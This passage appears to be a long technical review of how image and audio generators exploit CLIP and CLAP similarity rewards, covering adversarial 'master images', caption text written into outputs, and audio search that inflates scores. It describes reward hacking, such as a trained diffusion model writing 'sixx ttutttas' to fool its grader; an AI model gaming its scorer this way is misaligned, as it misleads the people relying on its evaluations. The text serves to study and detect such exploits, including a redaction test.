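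The first test used the titles and artists of ten famous artworks as texts. CLIP gave each real work a clearly higher score for its own title than for the others. But a single mined image scored higher than the matching artwork on all ten titles. The second test used the names of 25 object classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and counted how many real photographs of those classes the mined image outscored.

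| Image | Score for the artwork titles | Real photographs outscored |
|---|---|---|
| Real artworks, each on its own title | 0.27–0.33 | – |
| Gradient descent on pixels | 0.54–0.55 | 99.92% |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.45–0.49 | 99.76% |
| Latent variable evolution | 0.32–0.38 | 97.92% |

ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs per class, or 1,250 for the 25 classes. The image from gradient descent outscored all but one of them, and the evolved image outscored all but 26. To a person, the first looks like noise and the second like a grainy, high-contrast pattern. The PGD images resemble natural pictures with visible artifacts.

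The effect extends to untargeted texts. An image evolved for 25 classes scored about 0.27 on average for the other 975 class names. Scores declined gradually as the researchers targeted more classes with PGD, but even images aimed at all 1,000 classes scored as high as or higher than most real photographs. The researchers also fooled BLIP and SigLIP, two other image-text models.

To find which parts of an image produce its score, Freiberger and colleagues blurred one square of 75 × 75 pixels at a time. In the mined images, blurring almost any square lowered the score for the artwork titles by 0.1 to 0.2. In the real artworks, the changes were smaller and depended on which square was blurred. This fits the account of many small contributions, since a mined image's score depends on its whole surface rather than on one region, such as the face in a portrait.

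More recent work confirms that the weakness persists. *FoCLIP* (2025) repeats the artwork test and reports even higher scores. The program in *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) starts from a white canvas and uses only the value of the score. Its images reach high similarity to ordinary photo captions but remain visibly sparse. They are fragile, however, because cropping, blurring, resizing or compressing them affects the score, and they transfer poorly to other encoders.

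### The modality gap

Freiberger and colleagues explain the master images through the modality gap, the separation between CLIP's image vectors and text vectors. A well-matched photograph and caption typically score only about 0.3, which corresponds to an angle of 73 degrees. They hypothesize that this ceiling applies to natural images but not to every possible image. An unnatural image may get a vector outside the region of ordinary photographs and closer to the texts. Because the text vectors lie together, this image would be closer to many captions at once.

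A simplified calculation shows how much room this leaves. Suppose that n captions have vectors of length 1 and that every pair of them has a cosine of c. A vector that points toward their average then has the same score with each caption:

score = √((1 + (n − 1)c) / n).

With c = 0.2, the score is 0.53 for ten captions and 0.45 for 1,000. An image with this vector would outscore every correct photograph that scores 0.3, even though it matches no caption in particular. It would not outscore correct photographs if they scored 0.8. The calculation shows only that such a vector exists, but the mined images suggest that some images come close to producing it.

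The team tested the explanation by moving the two regions closer together. They calculated the average image vector and the average text vector for ImageNet, took the difference Δ, and shifted every vector:

image vector − 0.25Δ, text vector + 0.25Δ.

This halves the distance between the averages. The size of the shift was a compromise between reducing that distance and preserving as much of the model's accuracy as possible. After the shift, an evolved image that had outscored 97.9 percent of the real photographs outscored 1.3 percent. That drop exaggerates the benefit, because the image had been optimized for the unshifted scores. A new image evolved against the shifted model outscored 38.6 percent of the photographs.

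This is good evidence that the gap makes master images much easier to find, but not that it causes every adversarial texture. Ganz and Elad show that strong attacks on an ordinary image classifier, which has no text vectors, also produce meaningless patterns. The gap mainly explains why one image can fool CLIP on so many captions. The image has no recognizable content because the gradients correspond poorly to visible objects.

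Another experiment suggests that master images are too numerous to find and block. Freiberger and colleagues further trained CLIP to assign noise and evolved images to a special label. The old master image then scored well below real photographs, but a new search against the retrained model found another image that scored about as high as the average photograph of each class.

### Milder forms in 3D models and fine-tuned generators

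A 3D object optimized to match a prompt often has the right colors and patterns but the wrong shape. *Zero-Shot Text-Guided Object Generation with Dream Fields* (Jain, Mildenhall and colleagues, 2021) used a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network that gives the color and density at every point in space. Each step rendered the scene from a random direction and adjusted the network to raise the CLIP score of that view. When the CLIP score was the only objective, partly transparent matter floated in front of the camera and the scene filled the whole view. The textures reflected the caption, but the geometry was unrealistic.

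Lee and Chang (2022), in *Understanding Pure CLIP Guidance for Voxel Grid NeRF Models*, saw the same split when they stored color and density in a plain three-dimensional grid. A prompt describing a bag of trash and a park bench produced only the bag. Animals such as cats and zebras had the wrong shape with every method they tried, a failure that Jain and colleagues had described as repeated patterns on several sides of the object. The objective makes this likely because CLIP scores each view separately. An animal with a face on every side can score well from every direction, and the score includes no penalty for an impossible overall shape.

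In their survey *Text-to-3D Shape Generation*, Lee, Savva and Chang (2024) point to CLIP's training as one reason for the preference for surface patterns, since it may lead the image network to favor texture over spatial structure. In *Dream3D*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2022) blame both the random starting point and a score that measures overall agreement with the prompt but gives little guidance about structure. They generated a plausible shape first and let CLIP refine it. The starting point was only part of the problem, because CLIP guidance could still gradually distort the shape. They added a penalty to preserve it.

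Of the five CLIP models Lee and Chang compared, the largest, ViT-L/14, produced very noisy and incoherent objects, while two smaller models of the same type produced coherent ones. They suspect that adversarial images become easier to find once a model passes a certain size. For language models, by contrast, Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models withstood more optimization. Lee and Chang compared example images for only a handful of prompts, so their result is a reason not to assume that a larger CLIP model is safer, but it supports little beyond that.

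Lee and Chang also measured how much of the gain carries over to another CLIP model. For 153 prompts, they checked how often a model ranked the correct prompt first for a rendered object. For Dream Fields objects optimized with ViT-B/16, ViT-B/16 itself ranked the correct prompt first 93.5 percent of the time, but ViT-B/32 did so only 59.8 percent of the time. For Lee and Chang's best method, the figures were 98.7 and 88.2 percent. Part of the apparent match therefore existed only for the model used in the optimization, and the size of that part depended heavily on the method.

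Fine-tuned diffusion models usually lose realism before they lose all content. Clark and colleagues briefly tried the plain CLIP score as a reward for their DRaFT method, on prompts including "a raccoon washing dishes". The score rose, but after many training steps image quality fell, as it did in the examples from Kim and colleagues.

### Whether a strong generator prevents the problem

Much of the evidence comes from methods less constrained than modern image generators. *FuseDream*'s altered photograph and the highest-scoring master images came from changes to raw pixels, *CLIPDraw* used curves, and the 3D scenes started from random values with no training on real objects. One could argue that these results have little bearing on a model trained on huge numbers of real pictures, because such a model produces natural-looking images and an optimizer that can only steer it should never reach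 patterns like the master images.

Generating images through a decoder seems to limit the score. Evolution through Stable Diffusion's decoder reached 0.32 to 0.38 on the artwork titles, far below the 0.54 to 0.55 from optimizing raw pixels. Evolution's lack of gradients is probably not the main reason. Freiberger and colleagues also ran gradient descent through the same decoder, and the resulting image outscored 91.4 percent of the real photographs, slightly fewer than the evolved image did.

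The evolved images were still unrecognizable, but they are limited evidence about Stable Diffusion as a whole because the search bypassed its diffusion model. In normal use, the diffusion model supplies the decoder with codes that resemble those of real pictures. The evolutionary search could try any code, including ones the diffusion model would almost never produce. The experiment shows that a decoder trained on natural images can output unnatural ones, but not that the complete generator would do so when someone optimizes its prompt or starting noise.

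The dog in *FuseDream* is better evidence about complete generators, because BigGAN turned the latent code into the final image and *FuseDream* kept the random part of that code within its usual range. In this case the generator kept the picture natural and prevented noise, but it did not prevent a false gain in the score, because a generator confined to natural images can still produce a dog when the prompt describes a cat. GLIDE's CLIP guidance similarly inflated the score, and people found its images less convincing than those from classifier-free guidance.

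Training a generator's weights can remove its confinement to recognizable images, because the weights determine which images it produces. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which introduced DDPO, one reward favored images that are hard to compress. The diffusion model eventually lost all recognizable content and produced high-frequency noise. Noise is hard to compress, so it is what that reward asked for, and the experiment shows only that training can make a diffusion model produce it. None of the experiments described here shows a diffusion model producing pure noise after being fine-tuned on the CLIP score.

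A stronger generator may withstand more optimization before its images degrade. *Detection-Driven Object Count Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) adjusts the generator's text input until an image contains the right number of objects. With InstaFlow, a weaker model, this could turn oranges into a robot or frogs purple while the count stayed correct. Adding the CLIP score to the objective helped prevent such errors. With Stable Diffusion, they did not appear even without the CLIP term. The main reward was the object count, and the generator's weights stayed fixed, so the result may not apply to fine-tuning a generator on CLIP scores.

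The best counterexample with CLIP itself is in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025), which fine-tunes the flow model FLUX using a method called SRPO. With a large CLIP model as the reward, the images gained some realism and detail, though less than with rewards trained on human preferences, and the researchers observed no reward hacking. They credit the design of SRPO rather than the strength of FLUX, whose images had turned "oily" under a different reward and method in *DanceGRPO*. A strong generator can therefore be trained on a CLIP reward without visible damage, but its strength alone doesn't guarantee this.

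## Caption words copied into the output

A generator can also raise its CLIP score by writing words from the prompt into the picture. This lettering is easier to spot than the adversarial textures described above, but harder to call a fault, because posters and diagrams should contain words. It is also hard to tell how much of a score depends on the words.

### Why CLIP rewards lettering

In 2021, Goh and colleagues attached a paper label reading "iPad" to an apple, and CLIP's prediction shifted from the fruit toward the written word (described in Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau, *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, 2022). Researchers call this a typographic attack, and its strength depends on the word. In *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025), Wang, Zhao and Larson wrote each of 579 class names on 30,940 photographs that a CLIP model had classified correctly.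 With some names, the model assigned fewer than 5 percent of the photographs to the written class, and with others more than 20 percent.

The likely cause is the training data. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, ran text recognition on LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned web images. They found writing in 55 percent of the images, and in about 60 percent of those, at least one caption word also appeared in the picture. A network that can read the title on a book cover can often pick the right caption out of a training batch without recognizing anything else.

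OpenAI trained CLIP on a different collection, so these figures are only indirect evidence about its training data. LAION also used OpenAI's CLIP to filter LAION-2B, discarding image-caption pairs that scored below 0.28, which favored images containing words from their captions. In CC12M, a collection made without CLIP, 37 percent of the images contained text. Of all caption words in CC12M, 6 percent appeared in the images, compared with 15 percent in LAION-2B.

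Lin and colleagues then trained small CLIP models on sets of three million image-caption pairs in which every image contained writing. The model classified 19.3 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly when none of the writing in its training images matched the captions, but only 1.2 percent when every caption word appeared in the image. Writing in the images did little harm by itself, but captions that repeated it let the model match pairs without learning to recognize objects.

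OpenAI's trained CLIP model also relies on writing in images when it scores them. LAION images with writing had an average CLIP score of 0.336. Erasing the words that also appeared in the caption lowered the average to 0.299, while erasing random areas of similar shape lowered it only to 0.334. Images of a single word on a blank background averaged 0.317 when scored against that word, close to the 0.322 average for LAION images without writing scored against their captions. OpenCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on LAION-2B, gave the single-word images a higher average of 0.368.

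CLIP can read written text even when it isn't a familiar word. When Materzyńska and colleagues gave it pictures of 20,000 random letter strings, it picked the right string out of all 20,000 in 62 percent of cases, compared with 76 percent for real words. A generator can therefore raise its CLIP score by writing almost any prompt into the image, including one that is hard to draw.

### The TikZero redaction test

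Scientific figures are a good place to measure caption copying because most of them contain labels. *TikZero* turns a caption into a program in TikZ, a language for drawing figures. An earlier project, *AutomaTikZ* (2023), found that GPT-4 and Claude 2 tended to copy the caption visibly into the figure, which gave poor figures very high CLIP scores.

In *TikZero*, Belouadi, Ilg and colleagues (2025) tested how much such copying contributes to the similarity score. They generated figures for 1,000 captions and scored them with SigLIP, a model of the same kind as CLIP. They replaced every letter in the visible text with the letter 13 places further along the alphabet, so that "graph" became "tencu", and scored the figures again. Scores should fall further for figures that rely more on words shared with the caption.

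| Model | Score, original text | Score, scrambled text | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDEFICS 3 | 14.3 | 4.9 | 34% |
| AutomaTikZ v2 (VLM) | 0.8 | 0.3 | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8 | 13.3 | 42% |
| TikZero+ | 24.2 | 11.5 | 47% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder | 24.9 | 12.2 | 49% |
| AutomaTikZ v2 (LLM) | 15.8 | 8.0 | 51% |
| TikZero (Cos) | 10.1 | 7.2 | 72% |
| AutomaTikZ | 4.0 | 3.0 | 75% |
| TikZero (MSE) | 10.6 | 8.2 | 78% |

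The scores are multiplied by 100. The two basic TikZero models, Cos and MSE, differ only in the loss used to train them.

These two models kept most of their scores, perhaps because of their design. One network turns the caption into artificial image features, and a second network writes the drawing program from those features without receiving the caption's words. Most of the other models receive the caption as text and can copy from it. TikZero kept 61 percent of its score when the team fine-tuned it without giving the second network the caption, and 56 percent when they also supplied the caption as text. TikZero+, which also receives the caption as text but for which they retrained the second network from its initial weights, kept 47 percent.

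Scrambling the text also cut AutomaTikZ v2 (LLM)'s lead over TikZero (Cos) from 5.7 points to 0.8. Belouadi and colleagues conclude that the lead came mainly from matching strings. People who compared 100 sets of figures also saw little difference in how well the two systems matched the captions, with average ratings of −0.18 and −0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1.

A low share does not prove cheating, however. Figures made by people kept only 50.8 percent, because a good figure often needs words from its caption. GPT-4o kept less, but it still scored highest after scrambling, and people rated its figures the best match. Copying may therefore have widened GPT-4o's lead without being the reason for it.

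The share is also an imperfect measure. Scrambling leaves digits unchanged, and it replaces useful labels with nonsense, which may lower the score more than blank space would. A share calculated from a very low score means little, which may explain the 75 percent for the original AutomaTikZ.

Belouadi and colleagues did not train their models to raise the similarity score, and the general-purpose models were not built to do so either. The test therefore shows that copying caption words into the output raises the score, but not that a model trained to raise it would learn to copy them.

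### Optimizers that write the prompt

Materzyńska and colleagues optimized images to raise their CLIP score, as in *VQGAN-CLIP*. Images generated from prompts such as "peas" and "police" showed the named things along with letters from the words. Random strings, which have no visual meaning, were more likely than real words to produce lettering.

To test whether the lettering came from the score, they replaced CLIP's vectors with a projection that keeps 256 of the 512 dimensions. They had trained the projection to ignore writing while still recognizing objects. They then generated images for 1,000 real words and 1,000 random strings. Text-recognition software found lettering from the prompt about 29 percentage points less often with the projection than with ordinary CLIP. Two matching letters were enough to count, so many of these detections may not be readable words. Since only the score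 had changed, this is good evidence that CLIP's ability to read causes much of the lettering. The projection also lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 57 to 50 percent.

*Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023) shows similar images, with "peas", "corn" and "flower" written in them. With a learned prefix added to the words in the prompt, the images still contained text, but it was nonsense strings instead of the prompt's words.

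A generator that writes drawing code can copy caption words more easily than one that produces pixels, because a single command places a correctly spelled word on the canvas. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a language model that writes code for vector images, trained with GRPO mainly on the similarity between the image and the caption. To avoid "shortcuts via text rendering", the team removed illustrations of letters and other text from the training data. The model therefore doesn't train on prompts that call for text, but it can still write "dog" on a drawing of a dog. Training raised the CLIP score from 0.184 to 0.272 and a separate score based on questions about the image from 0.325 to 0.596. Because the second score also rose, the improvement probably didn't come only from lettering, although a model that answers questions about images may also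 read labels.

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, the DDPO paper, reports the best-known case in a diffusion model. The researchers trained Stable Diffusion on prompts that asked for a certain number of animals. For one prompt, the trained model drew eight turtles and wrote "sixx ttutttas" above them, approximating the words of the prompt instead of drawing the correct number.

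In this experiment, LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images in words, described each picture, and the reward was a BERTScore comparison of that description with the prompt rather than a CLIP score. The lettering raised the reward because LLaVA took the written number as the number of animals. LLaVA processes images with CLIP's image network, so Wang and colleagues expect it to share CLIP's weakness for text. The turtle images show that reinforcement learning can find a typographic exploit without using the reward's gradient, and that having a model describe the image in words does not remove the problem. The paper does not report how often this happened.

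### Repeated words in audio captions

The same problem arises in reverse when a system captions existing recordings. The audio stays fixed while training changes the text to raise the CLAP score. The captioner can then repeat words that CLAP associates strongly with the recording, even if this makes the caption ungrammatical.

Ahn, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing CLAP Reward with LLM Feedback*, added a penalty for repetition. Their captioner samples a caption, and the reward starts from the difference Δr between that caption's CLAP score and the score of a baseline caption. The penalty for a caption y is

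P(y) = 0.1 × (number of words − number of different words),

and the reward is

R = max(0, Δr − P(y)).

The team calculates R against two baselines, the captioner's own most likely caption and a human reference, and averages the results.

For example, "dog barking dog barking dog barking" has six words but only two different ones, so the penalty is 0.4, and the caption would have to beat the baseline by more than that to get any reward. But an ordinary caption like "a dog barks and a man speaks" also loses 0.1, because it contains "a" twice. This part of the reward has a minimum of zero, so it can fail to reinforce a repetitive caption but never makes it less likely.

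On AudioCaps, a collection of captioned recordings, the penalty made a large difference:

| Reward | Fluency errors (lower is better) | Word overlap with references (CIDEr) | Similarity in meaning to references |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP score only | 0.832 | 0.017 | 0.477 |
| CLAP score with penalty | 0.083 | 0.400 | 0.555 |
| CLAP score with penalty and language-model feedback | 0.026 | 0.411 | 0.560 |

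Most of the improvement came from the penalty. Feedback from a language model that graded the captions mainly reduced the remaining errors. Ahn and colleagues attribute the poor result without the penalty to repetition, but the table measures fluency and agreement with the references, not repetition. Human raters judged only the complete system, so their approval does not show the effect of the penalty alone.

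A penalty on repeated words does not stop a captioner from adding new ones. Hegde, Mahfuz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Audio Captions with Human Preferences*, trained a small network on CLAP's vectors to predict which captions people prefer, then used its output as the reward. Their captioner mostly exploited this reward by writing overlong captions. They subtracted

α · (1 − L_e/L_c) · max(0, L_c − L_e),

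where L_c is the caption's length, L_e is the expected length and α sets the strength. With their settings for AudioCaps, L_e = 13 and α = 0.4, a caption of length 15 loses about 0.11 and one of length 26 loses 2.6. Since the reward itself never exceeds 1, the penalty tolerates a slight excess but makes very long captions pointless.

### Could an audio generator speak the caption?

An audio generator might raise its score by reading the prompt aloud, the equivalent of writing it in a picture. This can work only if the scoring model can recognize spoken words. The original CLAP scored barely above chance on spoken keywords, so reading the prompt aloud is unlikely to raise its score much, but that result does not carry over to CLAP models trained on more speech.

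The risk is greater for a model that takes a clip as input and answers questions about it. Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, added a synthetic voice to videos and had it repeat a wrong answer. In one test, the share of questions on which Gemini 3.7 Flash chose that answer rose from 10 to 43 percent. For PandaGPT, an older model, the share barely changed, from 25 to 26 percent, which Chen and Ghadiyaram attribute to its poor speech recognition. These models judged video as well as sound, and nobody had optimized a generator against them. Still, if a more capable judge replaced CLAP, a generator could raise its reward by speaking the caption.

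### Running a redaction test

Anyone who trains an image generator on a similarity score can adapt the *TikZero* test to check for lettering:

1. Generate images with the original model and the optimized model, using the same prompts. Put prompts that ask for written text in a separate group.
2. Score all the images with the model used as the reward.
3. Remove the text. If the output is a program, scramble the letters in its visible strings. If it is an ordinary image, find the text with recognition software and fill in those areas from their surroundings, as Lin and colleagues did.
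4. As a control, fill in areas of the same size and shape elsewhere in copies of the unedited images. This shows how much the editing alone lowers the score.
5. Score the edited images and compare the optimized model's lead over the original model before and after the text was removed.

Suppose the original model scores 0.30 and the optimized one 0.38. With text removed from their images, they score 0.29 and 0.31, and the control edits lower both models' scores by 0.01. The optimized model's lead shrinks from 0.08 to 0.02, so about three quarters of the gain depended on lettering. The lead is a better measure here than the share of the score that remains, because even bad matches get CLIP scores well above zero. Here the optimized model keeps 82 percent of its score even though it loses most of its gain.

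Recognition software may miss malformed words such as "sixx ttutttas", so someone should also look through the images with the largest gains. If real images exist for the same prompts, running them through the same steps shows how much of the score normally depends on text.

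## Audio with high CLAP scores that does not match the prompt

Fewer experiments have tested CLAP than CLIP as a reward, and most of the CLAP experiments report only automatic measures. The clearest case of a misleading CLAP score comes from a search program that adjusts a synthesizer's settings to raise the score.

### Synthesizers and audio effects

*Creative Text-to-Audio Generation via Synthesizer Programming* (Cherep, Singh and Shand, 2024) describes CTAG, a program that controls a virtual synthesizer with 78 settings, such as the pitch of its oscillators, the amount of noise and how quickly a sound fades. For each prompt, CTAG starts from random settings. An evolutionary algorithm then proposes new ones for up to 300 rounds, guided by the CLAP scores of the resulting two-second sounds. The team chose an evolutionary algorithm because the synthesizer's gradients were too unstable to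 follow.

The prompts were 50 class labels from each of two collections of recordings, AudioSet and ESC-50. The team compared CTAG with two neural generators, AudioGen and AudioLDM, and with the real recordings in ESC-50.

| Source of the sounds | CLAP score, AudioSet labels | CLAP score, ESC-50 labels | Sounds that listeners identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTAG | 0.573 | 0.585 | 56.0% |
| AudioGen | 0.249 | 0.277 | 59.5% |
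| AudioLDM | 0.166 | 0.173 | 34.0% |
| Real recordings | – | 0.416 | – |

CTAG scored more than twice as high as AudioGen and outscored the real recordings. In the listening test, ten people each heard 60 sounds made for ten of the AudioSet labels, including "chainsaw" and "bicycle bell". They picked one of the ten labels for each sound, so guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. They identified CTAG's sounds slightly less often than AudioGen's, a difference well within the margin of error. They were less confident about CTAG's sounds and more inclined to call them artistic interpretations than realistic portrayals.

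CTAG's sounds therefore convey their prompts, much as a sketch conveys an object, and the team wanted them to be abstract. But CTAG's CLAP score misleadingly suggests that it fits the prompts far better than AudioGen, an advantage that listeners did not find.

Picking one label out of ten is also an easy test, since a listener can succeed by ruling out the other nine. Cherep and colleagues gave automatic classifiers a harder test with 50 labels. The classifiers correctly identified 26.2 percent of CTAG's sounds for the AudioSet labels and 16.4 percent for the ESC-50 labels, compared with 51.6 and 54.0 percent of AudioGen's. The classifiers were trained on real recordings, so some of their errors probably occurred because synthesizer sounds differ from the training data.

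The comparison may be somewhat unfair to AudioGen, which received bare labels as prompts. Adding "Sound of a" before each label raised the classifier's accuracy on AudioGen's ESC-50 sounds from 54 to 69 percent. Better prompts might also have raised its CLAP score, though probably not enough to close such a wide gap.

When the team compared several search algorithms, the one that reached the highest CLAP scores also produced the sounds that the classifier identified most often, so raising the score seems to have helped over at least part of the range. The experiments do not show at what score it stopped helping.

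A study of audio effects gives more direct evidence, because people rated how well each result matched its prompt. *FxSearcher* (Ki, Kim and colleagues, 2025) starts from a recording of speech or an instrument and a prompt that describes how it should sound. It passes the recording through up to six effects, including distortion, pitch shift and reverb. It searches for the best values of 26 settings in at most 100 attempts, using only the value of the CLAP score.

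The team found that raising the similarity to the prompt alone often gave overly processed audio. They therefore subtracted the similarity to a second text, which describes a "harsh, distorted, muddy, unclear, oversaturated, unpleasant sound". They then compared the two versions of the search:

| Measure | Prompt similarity only | With the subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| CLAP score for the prompt | 0.482 | 0.456 |
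| Match with the prompt, rated from 1 to 5 | 2.99 | 3.47 |
| Fréchet distance (lower is better) | 14.19 | 11.23 |
| Word error rate for speech | 53.0% | 37.5% |

Without the subtraction, the CLAP score was higher, but the 16 raters scored the match to the prompt about half a point lower, and speech recognition software got more of the words wrong. Both versions used the same effects and the same kind of search, so the difference comes from the objective, which makes this overoptimization in the strict sense. However, raters may have marked some clips down for sounding unpleasant, even though they were asked about the match.

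Ki and colleagues also compared their program with LLM2FX, in which a language model chooses the settings from the text alone, and Text2FX, which follows the gradient of the CLAP score.

| Program | CLAP score, speech | Rated match, speech | CLAP score, instruments | Rated match, instruments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM2FX | 0.232 | 1.77 | 0.341 | 2.70 |
| FxSearcher | 0.447 | 3.48 | 0.464 | 3.46 |
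| Text2FX | 0.527 | 2.28 | 0.561 | 3.19 |

Across the three programs, the ratings rise and then fall as the CLAP score increases, but the programs are not stages of one optimization. Text2FX can use only effects that have a gradient, such as equalizers and reverb, which may account for some of its low ratings.

### Training a generator on CLAP alone

TangoFlux is an open text-to-audio generator trained on real recordings. Gu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on detailed captions written by language models, which raised its CLAP score from 0.326 to 0.546. They then applied GRPO with different rewards. Two of these rewards, the Fréchet distance and the KL metric, compare the output with real audio. The KL metric measures how similar a classifier's labels are for a generated clip and a real one.

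| Reward | CLAP score (higher is better) | Fréchet distance (lower is better) | KL metric (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before GRPO) | 0.546 ± 0.034 | 161.9 ± 5.5 | 1.028 ± 0.011 |
| CLAP score | 0.565 ± 0.033 | 171.8 ± 5.5 | 1.060 ± 0.014 |
| Fréchet distance | 0.553 ± 0.027 | 157.7 ± 5.3 | 1.090 ± 0.018 |
| KL metric | 0.559 ± 0.030 | 167.5 ± 6.4 | 1.021 ± 0.018 |
| All three | 0.567 ± 0.030 | 158.8 ± 5.7 | 1.012 ± 0.019 |

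Training on CLAP alone raised the CLAP score by 0.02 and worsened the Fréchet distance and the KL metric. The error margins for the CLAP score overlap almost completely, so even the intended improvement is uncertain. The margins overlap slightly for the Fréchet distance and not at all for the KL metric, so the KL metric is the best evidence of damage here.

The KL metric is also the measure most closely related to the prompt, because it depends on which kinds of sound the classifier detects. But it worsened by only about 3 percent, and it compares each clip with a single recording, even though a clip can fit the caption without resembling that recording. Gu and colleagues did not run a listening test, so we don't know whether anyone would notice the change.

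The other rows of the table suggest that the problem is not specific to CLAP. Training on the Fréchet distance alone worsened the KL metric even more than training on CLAP did. Training on all three rewards together gave a CLAP score at least as high as training on CLAP alone, without the damage. The generator could therefore reach the higher score without moving away from real audio, but the CLAP reward alone did not favor staying close to it.

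Optimizing CLAP alongside other rewards can also lower the CLAP score. *AV-GRPO* (2026) trains a generator of video with sound and rewards the audio for its quality, its CLAP score and its synchronization with the picture. During training, the generator learned a shortcut that raised quality and synchronization but lowered the CLAP score. The developers therefore made training ignore the other two rewards whenever the average CLAP score of a group of outputs falls below a threshold, until the average recovers.

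### Pulling the output toward real recordings

CLAP can also enter training through a target other than the prompt. Karchkhadze, Salami Kavaki and colleagues (2024), in *Latent CLAP Loss for Better Foley Sound Synthesis*, fine-tuned AudioLDM to produce seven kinds of sound effect, including footsteps, rain and gunshots. They first tried adding CLAP similarity directly to the training loss, but this required a lot of computing power and proved ineffective. They then trained a smaller network to predict CLAP vectors from the compressed form of audio that AudioLDM works with. The loss for the generator became

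L = L_diffusion + λ · w(n) · ‖v_real − v_generated‖²,

where L_diffusion is the ordinary training loss, v_real is the CLAP vector of a real recording and v_generated is the predicted vector for the generator's output. The weight w(n) = 10^(−n/200) reduces the influence of the noisier steps, which have higher n. The setting λ controls how much the CLAP term counts.

The team trained models with different values of λ for 100 epochs (passes through the training data). As λ increased, the average Fréchet distance improved up to a point and then got worse. This pattern resembles overoptimization, but it has other possible explanations. With a large λ, the ordinary diffusion loss has little influence, which could degrade the audio even if the CLAP term measured quality perfectly. The generator might also have exploited errors in the small network rather than in CLAP itself. The team reported only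 the Fréchet distance for this comparison, so we cannot tell which explanation is correct.

The term also barely raised the CLAP similarity between output and prompt, which went from 0.65 to 0.66 in one version of the model and from 0.30 to 0.31 in another. The audio still improved at the values of λ that the team chose. In the better version, the Fréchet distance fell from 7.47 to 6.52. In surveys with 40 listeners for each kind of sound, the average rating on a scale from 0 to 10 rose from 6.00 to 6.40 for quality and from 6.55 to 7.03 for fit with the sound class.

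Real recordings received only 5.55 for quality and 6.03 for fit. Karchkhadze and colleagues suggest that recordings often contain unrelated noise, whereas the generated clips present the intended sound more cleanly. A CTAG clip can score higher than real recordings because it is a clearer example of the sound, so a higher score should be checked but is not proof of exploitation.

The study also tested discarding clips whose CLAP similarity to the prompt fell below a threshold. This improved the Fréchet distance for three of the four models but worsened it for the best model, from 6.52 to 7.05.

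### Stacked sound events

A toy model shows how stacking the sounds that a prompt names can raise the CLAP score. Suppose that each vector has three coordinates, which stand for the amount of barking, the amount of car horn and the amount of background noise. The prompt "a dog barks, then a car horn sounds" has the vector (1, 1, 0). A natural clip with both events and some street noise has the vector (1, 1, 1), so its score is

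(1 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 0) / (√3 × √2) = 0.82.

Suppose the generator fills the clip with barks and horns until little of the background remains, and the vector becomes (1, 1, 0.2). The score rises to 0.99. Adding events can raise the score just as much as removing background. If five times as many barks and horns made those two coordinates five times as large, the vector would be (5, 5, 1), which also scores 0.99 because it points in the same direction as (1, 1, 0.2).

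None of the coordinates records time, so a bark followed by a horn, a horn followed by a bark, and both sounds at once all get the same score.

The toy model also suggests that leaving out an event lowers the score less when the prompt lists more events. For a prompt with n equally strong events, a clip that contains all but one of them and no background scores √((n − 1)/n), which is 0.71 for two events and 0.89 for five. Adding a fifth sound that is hard to generate would therefore raise the score only a little.

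Real CLAP vectors fit this model only loosely. Sounds add up only approximately, repeating a sound need not strengthen its coordinate in proportion, and real recordings score far below 0.99. Still, experiments on unoptimized audio support parts of the model. Xue, Guo and colleagues found rough additivity, and there is also good evidence that CLAP ignores the order of sounds. *T2A-Feedback* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) used clips with known sequences of events and compared each correct description with one that reversed the order. CLAP scored the correct description higher for 49.6 percent of 450 clips with two events and 53.7 percent of 200 clips with three, where chance is 50 percent. *Don't CLAP* (Cheng and Lerch, 2026) found similar results in music for which of two instruments enters first.

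CLAP is better at detecting that an event is missing. Wang, Lei and colleagues added a random event to the true caption of a recording and checked which caption scored higher. The true caption did in 69 to 86 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. This is well above chance, so the score does somewhat reward a generator for including every event. Comparing each event separately with its own part of the audio raised accuracy to 90 percent or more on all three datasets.

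No published study appears to have counted repeated or overlapping events in audio optimized for CLAP. Researchers have measured CLAP's insensitivity to order and its rough additivity on ordinary clips, but it is an inference that an optimizer exploits these properties. CTAG's results cannot settle the question, because its synthesizer suits short, single sounds and each prompt named one kind of sound.

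Wang, Lei and colleagues judge the order of events in a clip by separating it into one track per event and using the volume of each track to find when the event starts and ends. Using this method to compare clips generated from the same prompts before and after optimization would test directly whether events overlap more or begin in the wrong order. Counting the loud stretches in each track would show whether events repeat more often. Separation software makes mistakes, especially with clips that contain many sounds, so someone would also have to listen to a sample of the clips.

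Until someone runs such a test, stacked events are a plausible risk for prompts that specify a sequence. The same tendency may do no harm for a prompt like "heavy rain", since the user wants a steady sound without much else.

### CLAP-ranked training in TangoFlux

The strongest evidence in CLAP's favor comes from the development of TangoFlux. Hung, Majumder and colleagues (*TANGOFLUX*, 2026) trained the model in rounds of preference optimization, using CLAP scores to rank the generated clips. In each round, they drew 20,000 prompts and generated five clips for each. They then trained the generator to prefer the highest-scoring clip for each prompt over the lowest-scoring one. The next round started from the improved generator and used it to produce new clips.

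The loss has two parts:

L = L_DPO + L_FM.

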